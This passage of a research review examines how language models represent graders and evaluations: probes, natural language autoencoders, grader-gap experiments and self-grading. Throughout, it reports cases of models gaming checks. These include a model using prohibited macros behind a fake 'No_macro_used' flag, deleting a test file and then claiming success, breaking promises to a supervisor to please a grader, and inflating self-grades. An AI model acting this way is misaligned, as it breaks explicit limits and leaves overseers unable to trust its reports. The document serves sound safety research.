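The probe scores also did not predict what the models wrote. Heidari and colleagues collected three responses to each of 1,000 MASK questions and had GPT-5.4 rate from 0 to 3 how clearly each response showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9% of every model's responses scored 0. The correlation between a question's probe score and its GPT-5.4 score was at most 0.19 in absolute value, and for most of the models, scores from a random direction correlated as strongly.

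The scores depended heavily on the judge's instructions. With a looser rubric, GPT-5.4 gave a positive score to between 57% and 67% of responses from the further-trained Olmo models, compared with about 3 to 6% under the strict one. The researchers read 80 responses, drawn from four models, that had scored highly only under the loose rubric. Four of these responses explicitly discussed evaluation, and most of the others discussed the role or the instructions in the prompt. An automated monitor could miscount metagaming in the same way, so a rise over training is better evidence than any single percentage.

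Heidari and colleagues also steered four models by adding the probe's direction to their activations while the models were writing. Pushing towards "test" raised the average judged score of three of the models, by between 0.2 and 1.5 points. The models can evidently use this direction when they write, but this doesn't show that they believed they were being tested before they were steered. Similarly, pushing a model towards the concept of elephants would probably make it mention elephants, even if it hadn't believed that one was present.

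### Natural language autoencoders

A probe can find only the concept its designer had in mind. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that needs no such list. The researchers work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They start with two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the average error

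$$\|h - R(z)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ the verbaliser's description and $R(z)$ the reconstruction. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so the verbaliser learns to include it. The finished tools recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, and some of it is often false. For a text about a royal dynasty, the description might include a false claim that the text names a particular king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that these false claims usually fit the theme of the text, and that claims which recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They therefore read the descriptions for themes rather than details.

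Nobody can observe what a model believes about a test, so the researchers had no correct answers to compare the tool's descriptions with. They instead checked whether the tool behaves sensibly. Its descriptions mention evaluation more often for test transcripts than for transcripts of real use, and less often when someone rewrites a test to look more realistic. The researchers also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into steering directions. When they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, the model changed its rhyme about half the time. In a toy setting, the same method altered which responses Claude Opus 4.6 treated as likely to earn reward.

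These checks give good reason to trust the descriptions on broad themes such as rabbits and tests, but descriptions of graders are harder to trust. The verbaliser is a copy of a model that was trained on a lot of text about coding tasks and their tests. When it receives an activation that encodes only "code that has to work", it may add a grader to its description because graders usually go with such code.

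### Unstated thoughts about graders

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes two cases from training. In the first, the instructions prohibited macros and scripts. The model used macros anyway and added a variable named `No_macro_used`, set to true, at the top of its program. The variable had no effect. The verbaliser described it as a trick and a marker for potential checkers, though the model's own text never mentioned grading.

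In the second case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Descriptions at about 10% of the tokens referred to a grader, and some mentioned worry about a penalty. The prompt had said that most of the reward came from fixing the tests, so, unsurprisingly, the model represented a grader here.

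Anthropic called the phenomenon rare and did not test whether it affected the model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, an older tool that breaks activations down into a fixed set of features, had a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders, and Anthropic suspects they were too small to have learned one. The useless variable, which has no obvious purpose except to influence whoever or whatever reads the code, is the best evidence in either case because it doesn't depend on the verbaliser.

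### Measuring grader awareness during training

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a systematic study of training on coding tasks, using a version of Mythos 5 that differed from the final one. Anthropic first sorted the tasks by how likely each was to encourage "grader hacking", where a model exploits weaknesses in a grader that is itself a model. It then took 50 random tokens of the model's own text from each transcript, and an automated judge searched the verbaliser's descriptions of those tokens for references to graders. A copy of Claude then read the descriptions in context and decided whether the model was aware of a grader without saying so.

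Unstated grader awareness was prevalent in some kinds of task, mainly high-risk ones. It was usually passive, meaning the model seemed to represent that a grader existed but did nothing about it. In some transcripts, almost all from high-risk tasks, it was exploitative, meaning the model seemed to consider how the grader would interpret its actions.

In one example from training, the model found the finished solution to its task in the project's history and copied from it. In its written reasoning, it presented its choices as ordinary engineering. The verbaliser described "reasoning that must appear as 'good engineering practice' not just 'matching the grader'".

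False positives could inflate these results. If the judge wrongly flagged a grader in 1% of descriptions, about 40% of transcripts, which have 50 descriptions each, would contain at least one false positive, and the second reader would have to catch them all. A constant error rate would affect high-risk and low-risk tasks equally, so it can't explain the difference between them, but a higher error rate on high-risk tasks could. This might happen if those tasks contained more talk about style and quality.

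Anthropic therefore compared the results with probes, which can't invent details. It built them by contrasting the prompt "The Assistant is writing code:" with versions that added a training episode, a grade for correctness or style, or a judge that the assistant was exploiting. Activations from high-risk tasks scored higher on these probes than activations from low-risk tasks. Among the high-risk transcripts, those the verbaliser had flagged for grader awareness scored higher than the rest. Sparse autoencoders again found nothing. The probe results make it unlikely that the verbaliser simply made the graders up, but both methods might be detecting a general, school-like association with marked work.

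Awareness also grew over training, mostly in the high-risk tasks. Passive awareness rose more than exploitative awareness. A monitor that checked the written reasoning for references to guidelines that weren't in the task also flagged more transcripts as training continued, but far fewer than the verbaliser did.

This growth is the best evidence against explaining the results by associations learned from text alone. The model had been trained on text about exams and marking before reinforcement learning began, so that text alone doesn't explain why awareness rose afterwards, mainly where graders were easiest to exploit. The pattern fits the possibility that reward strengthens representations of graders that a model has already learned from text. But the model's outputs also changed during training. As it picked up habits that graders reward, its text may have come to look more like work written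 for a marker, and the verbaliser may have responded to the text.

### Does grader awareness change what the model does?

Anthropic tested this by steering the model away from grader awareness in a sample of high-risk tasks. The researchers kept the steering weak enough that output quality barely fell, and compared its effects with those of a meaningless direction built from "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". The steered model less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. The reward for its behaviour also fell, with the largest drop under the direction that most specifically targeted exploiting a judge.

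So the representation has some causal role, at least in how the model presents its work. The model's solutions changed little, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned tendencies. The effect may also not depend on a belief about graders. One of the prompts used to derive the steering directions contains the phrase "a style that explicitly exploits an LLM judge", so steering against that direction might suppress stylistic flourishes directly. Elsewhere in the same system card, Anthropic acknowledges this kind of confound in its directions about being tested.

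The verbaliser detected little grader awareness in coding sessions from Anthropic's own use of the model, so the awareness seems to depend on something particular to training tasks. The researchers then rewrote some training prompts to resemble real use. This made the three habits less common and lowered reward, but it reduced grader awareness only modestly, so the original prompts must also encourage the habits in some other way.

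### A concept or a probability?

A model could have a concept of its grader without assigning any particular probability to a claim about it. A probe's score isn't a probability. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would leave it unchanged. We could convert scores into probabilities, for instance by observing that 80% of the prompts with a certain score come from tests, but that 80% would be our probability that a prompt is a test, given the network's activation. The network itself might behave as though it were certain, or as though the question didn't matter.

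The verbaliser's output doesn't contain probabilities either. If descriptions mention a grader at 10% of tokens, that doesn't mean the model assigns a 10% probability to being graded. One description in the macro case begins "the grader likely checks", but the word "likely" comes from the verbaliser, which is unreliable about much larger details. Anthropic cautions that a description alone indicates only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

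Anthropic came closest to measuring such a probability, by asking the model to state one. It used automated audits in which one copy of Mythos 5 put another in situations that might draw out bad behaviour. After each conversation, the researchers asked the copy under test to rate from 0 to 1 how likely it was that the conversation was a synthetic test, and averaged three answers. These stated probabilities were sensible in some respects, since they were higher for audits than for real coding sessions and higher when the scenario looked more suspicious.

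However, Anthropic notes that a model might conclude that it was in a test only because the question made it think carefully. A model's stated confidence can also be misleading on simpler subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports a surprising number of cases in which that model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

Smolin and Wilder found that one hidden number could account for a strong model's judgments and decisions about a patient. If Mythos 5 had one such number for "this is a test", its ratings, its probe scores and the verbaliser's descriptions should largely flag the same conversations. Across the audits, the correlations between them were positive but small. Anthropic suggests that the methods may capture different kinds of awareness, or may just be noisy. Either way, the results don't support treating all three as measures of one underlying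 probability.

The ratings also concern whether a test is taking place, which is a different claim from "the grader will pass this answer". The evidence that models represent claims like the latter comes mainly from the exploitative cases. A model that falsely labels its program as free of macros seems to represent that a checker might look for such a label and that the label could cause the checker to pass the program wrongly. The first claim is about the checker's behaviour and the second is about its reliability, so a model can apparently represent both kinds. But we can't tell from the useless variable whether the model thought the trick would probably work or only that it was worth trying.

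## Are language models' beliefs about their graders accurate, and do they act on them?

One way to test whether a model's belief about its grader affects its behaviour is to change the belief and see whether the behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, based their measure of reward-seeking on this idea.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is the simplest way to change a model's belief, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or suspect a test. When the researchers put a conflict between a grader and a user in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote its code in the user's preferred style. They therefore finetuned models on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that a language model wrote as though a false claim were true. The documents describe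 what a grader rewards but never show a model responding to it, so that the finetuned model can't simply imitate an example.

Suppose the documents claim that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, over ordinary loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. The researchers saw this kind of inference in early trials, when a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would endorse EU law, and started using comprehensions.

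To rule this out, they set the grader $G$ against another authority $D$. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a feature $f$ and that $D$ prefers its opposite, and the other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $R$ is the share of a copy's outputs that have the feature. If 80% of the first copy's programs use comprehensions and 30% of the second copy's do, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. For most comparisons they replaced each rate with its log-odds, because a rate that starts near 0 or 100% has little room to move.

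The opposing authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership, or a fictional EU regulation, which served as a control because a coding model has little reason to follow it. Each authority's set of documents had the same number of texts and almost the same number of tokens. The researchers also compared pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader, and repeated everything with two other style choices, one between single and double quotation marks and the other between two ways of handling errors.

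Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader, but they haven't confirmed it with a better-trained version.

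### What the o3 checkpoints did

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, none of which had received safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest against all three opposing authorities. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The grader gap clearly grew on short Python tasks, but its growth was uncertain on a set of ordinary programming exercises, where the estimated probability that it had grown was between 60% and 81%, depending on the opposing authority.

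Because using quotation marks is harmless, the researchers also tested whether the model would be honest. In this test, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a coding task, and it can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of the model learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, while the other copy learned the reverse.

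| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the grader was said to reward completion, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high for the early checkpoint and nearly 70 times as high for the late one. The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive in a second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

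The late checkpoint's 87% rate was about the same as before it read any documents, so the figure doesn't mean that the documents made it more dishonest. Only the documents that described an honest grader changed its behaviour. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below where it started, perhaps because they all discussed honesty, which made it more prominent. Comparing the two copies is therefore more informative than looking at either rate alone. The late checkpoint may already have assumed that graders reward completion, but the experiment didn't measure its beliefs beforehand.

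In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint considered whether the exercise tested honesty. It reasoned that the grader runs unit tests and would fail an honest report that the task was impossible. It then made the promise and broke it. The model doesn't always need special training documents to favour a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a user asking a late checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

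Training that rewards cheating also increased the gap. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained gpt-oss-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks with unit tests, and both learned to pass by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently judged that Kimi K2.5 adopted cheating less strongly, which somewhat supports the measure.

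### What the grader gap measures

The gap may have grown only because the late o3 checkpoint remembered the synthetic documents better, since it mentioned them in its reasoning more often than the early one. When Højmark and colleagues counted only outputs whose reasoning recalled the documents correctly, the gap still almost certainly grew, but this left very few outputs from the early checkpoint. All four checkpoints' answers to direct questions about the documents showed that they had learned what the grader was supposed to prefer. The gap also grew among outputs with similar amounts of reasoning.

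Another possibility is that graders are closer to the subject of coding than users or company leaders are, so a model that thought more about code might also think more about graders. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but haven't done so. All the o3 results also come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Because the researchers had to adjust their documents and training extensively to get reliable results, a small gap in a new model could mean that the method had failed.

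Even a perfect version of the experiment would not measure a probability. The gap depends both on how strongly a model believes the documents and on how much it cares about the grader. Let $p$ be the probability that the first copy gives to "the grader prefers comprehensions", and suppose the second copy gives this claim $1-p$. Suppose also, ignoring the opposing authority, that each copy's log-odds of writing a comprehension equal a constant plus $w$ times the difference between its probabilities for the two preferences, where $w$ is how much the model cares. The gap in log-odds is then

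$$2w(2p-1).$$

A model with $p = 0.75$ and $w = 4$ has a gap of 4, and so does a model with $p = 1$ and $w = 2$. We would need a separate measurement of $p$ or $w$ to tell them apart.

Asking the model what each authority prefers can give a misleading measure of $p$, because the answers can reflect whom the model wants to please. The version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that EU law preferred comprehensions and the leadership preferred loops. It answered correctly 99% of the time when asked about the leadership's preference, but only 31% of the time when asked about EU law's. In 18% of its answers about EU law, it recalled both preferences correctly, reasoned about what the leadership would want to hear, and gave the leadership's preference instead.

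### Can models tell when their work will pass?

The beliefs in these experiments were false by design, so the results don't show how accurate a model's own beliefs about its graders are. The belief that a piece of work will pass is the easiest to check, because the grader soon gives a verdict.

Researchers first studied this mainly with short-answer questions. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models for the probability that their answers were right, and trained them to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. Large models did fairly well at both, at least on the kinds of question they had trained on. Those models are several generations old, and recalling a fact is much simpler than completing a long task.

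Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extended the idea to coding agents. They had an agent attempt 100 difficult software tasks and asked another agent built on the same model for the probability that each solution would succeed. Success meant passing tests that neither agent could see, so the second agent was assigning a probability to a behaviour claim about a checker.

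| Model | Average predicted chance of success after reading the solution | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The agents also struggled to tell good solutions from bad ones. They gave a random success a higher probability than a random failure between 51% and 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did slightly better before they had seen any solution, though the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the agents from the difficulty of the task. For one task, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before seeing a solution, because a crucial name would be hard to find without outside documentation. After reading a tidy solution, an agent estimated 82%, but the solution failed.

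Telling the agents to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence, but it lowered the probabilities GPT-5.2-Codex gave to good and bad solutions by nearly the same amount. The researchers got much better calibration for that model by adjusting its original probabilities to match past results. This kind of adjustment can lower an average from 73% to 35%, but it can't identify which solutions will pass. For the other two models, looking for bugs lowered the probabilities of bad solutions more than those of good ones, so it may have given them new information, although 100 tasks were too few to be sure.

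Newer agents have a similar problem when they write their own tests. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents add features to a program in stages, and hidden tests check each stage. The agents' own tests passed at the end of about 74% of stages. In those stages, the hidden tests for the new feature passed 52.7% of the time, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. When an agent's own tests failed at the end of a stage, the hidden ones still passed 45.2% of the time. Agents usually dismissed failures of their own tests, but their bigger mistake was to treat a pass as a reason to stop, since it was only weak evidence that the hidden tests would pass.

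### Training a model to report its chances

Part of this overconfidence may come from the reward. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a reward based only on correctness is indifferent to the model's confidence, so training does nothing to discourage confident errors in particular. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a remedy that Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025, which rewards the answer and the stated confidence together. If $c$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and $q$ is the confidence, one such reward is

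$$c - (q-c)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score, so for any given answer the model does best by reporting the true probability $p$ that the answer is right. Its average reward is then $p^2$, which also favors choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36, while one with a 30% chance gets 0.09.

During training, though, "right" means that the verifier accepted the answer. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are true, and the verifier accepts all of these and a third of the false ones, so that it accepts 80% overall. If the model can't tell which false answers will get through, this reward trains it to report 80%, even if the prompt asks for the probability that the answer is true. The 80% is a calibrated behaviour claim about the verifier, and anyone who reads it as the chance that the answer is true will be overconfident.

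### Predicting a judge's score

Many graders are language models that give scores instead of running tests, which makes it harder to define a correct prediction. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) tests whether a model can predict the scores such a judge will give its open-ended answers for qualities such as helpfulness. It reports that a base model already approximates the judge substantially, and that after some further training, the judge's score is often among the model's five most likely predictions. This is a lenient standard, since five guesses would cover half of a ten-point scale. *RPRA* (2026) uses a coarser scale of great, ok and bad, and sometimes gives the predictor a report card on the answering model's past performance.

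The improvements in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* carried over to judges that the model hadn't trained with. This is useful in practice, but it suggests that the model has learned what judges generally rate highly and perhaps little about its own judge. A model that could predict only a typical judge's ratings would miss errors peculiar to individual judges. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that language-model judges are badly overconfident, that the order of the options can change their decisions, and that a single token can fool them.

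If the judge and the model share a base model, the model might predict the judge's reaction by considering how it would react itself. Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues found some evidence for this kind of self-knowledge in a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They trained a model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether it would choose a short-term or a long-term benefit. They then trained a second model to make the same predictions about the first, using the same examples of the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it was using information about itself that wasn't in the training examples. It had this advantage on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

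Knowing its own reactions helps a model predict a similar judge, but it doesn't give the model an independent way to notice the judge's mistakes. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 points higher than other models'. Using a different model as the judge may not help enough. Before seeing any solutions, the three models in the experiment predicted whether each attempt would pass. They agreed on 87% of tasks, but were right on only 13% of those.

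### What a direct test would need

A model that predicts its scores accurately may still misjudge how reliable the grader is. We also can't work out the model's view of the grader's reliability from its confidence in its own work. Suppose the model gives an answer an 80% chance of passing and an 80% chance of being correct. The probability that the grader gets this answer wrong could then be anywhere from 0%, if the answer passes exactly when it is correct, to 40%, if the answer is never both incorrect and failed.

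In a direct test, the model would therefore give three probabilities for each answer: that a named grader will pass it, that it is correct, and that the grader's verdict will be wrong. Researchers would need a way to establish correctness independently of the grader. They could use coding tasks with a weak set of tests as the grader and a much more thorough set as the standard, or have a grader judge informal explanations of mathematical claims already settled by formal proof. The tasks should include wrong answers that pass and correct answers that fail, since estimating the third probability would be trivial if the grader made no errors.

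The researchers should check whether the model assigns a higher probability of grading error to the answers that the grader misjudges. Calibration alone would not be enough, because a model could achieve it by giving the grader's overall error rate for every answer. They should also use at least two graders with different weaknesses, because a model relying only on what graders generally like would make the same predictions for both.

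To test whether the model acts on these probabilities, researchers could let it choose between submitting an answer, revising it and asking for a second opinion, with different penalties for each mistake. Probes could provide another measurement. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes a probe that averages a coding agent's activations at the points where it chooses actions and uses the result to predict whether the task will succeed. A similar probe for "the grader will be wrong" would be useful if it predicted errors that the model's stated probabilities missed and worked on graders that the researchers hadn't used to build it.

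### Rewarding a model with its own grade

The distinction between predicting a verdict and judging the work disappears from the reward if the model grades itself. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. ("Wireheading" means controlling the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.) The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, or summarised news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

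- In the control condition, the model produced only an answer, and an outside measure of its accuracy set the reward.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its answer from 0 to 1, but the reward still came from the outside measure.
- In the "self-grade" condition, the model's grade was its reward.

The honest and self-grade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from the link between grade and reward. Africa and Ting also prove that a model that maximises reward would give itself a grade of 1 in every round, if it always can and honest work earns at most $r < 1$ in a round. Being honest in a round loses at least $1 - r$, and the model can't recover this later because it could already get the maximum in every future round.

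The models' behaviour mostly fitted this prediction. When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. The average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries but only by about 0.20 on film reviews. Africa and Ting suspect that inflating grades becomes worthwhile sooner on ambiguous tasks, where the model is less likely to earn a high reward honestly. But Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

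Cutting the link between grade and reward helped but didn't make all the grades accurate. In the honest condition, grades still exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 on summaries, though they were about right or slightly too low on arithmetic and film reviews. Some of the gap may come from the outside measure, which scores a summary by how many words it shares with a reference summary and so gives low scores to good summaries that use different words.

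The inflated grades also don't show that the models came to believe their summaries were excellent. Training strengthened the output "1" because reward followed it, and as Turner argued, that can happen without any thought about reward. Read as forecasts of reward, the grades in the self-grade condition were all correct, because the reward equaled the grade. The reversed grader, which passes whatever the agent expects to pass, made forecasts true in the same way. Researchers would have to ask the models about the quality of their summaries when the answer no longer affected the reward to find out what they believed.

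A model's own judgments can sometimes be a useful training signal if the model can't set its reward directly. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) had two small models invent tasks and judge eight times whether they could do each one. The reward was the share of judgments that agreed with the majority. After 30 rounds, both models were better at recognising unanswerable questions from an outside dataset. Their scores rose from 56 to 63 and from 62 to 68 out of 100. But the models also learned to invent tasks that made agreement easy, which the researchers had to filter out. One filter removed tasks that mentioned images or video, because a text-only model could consistently judge such tasks impossible.
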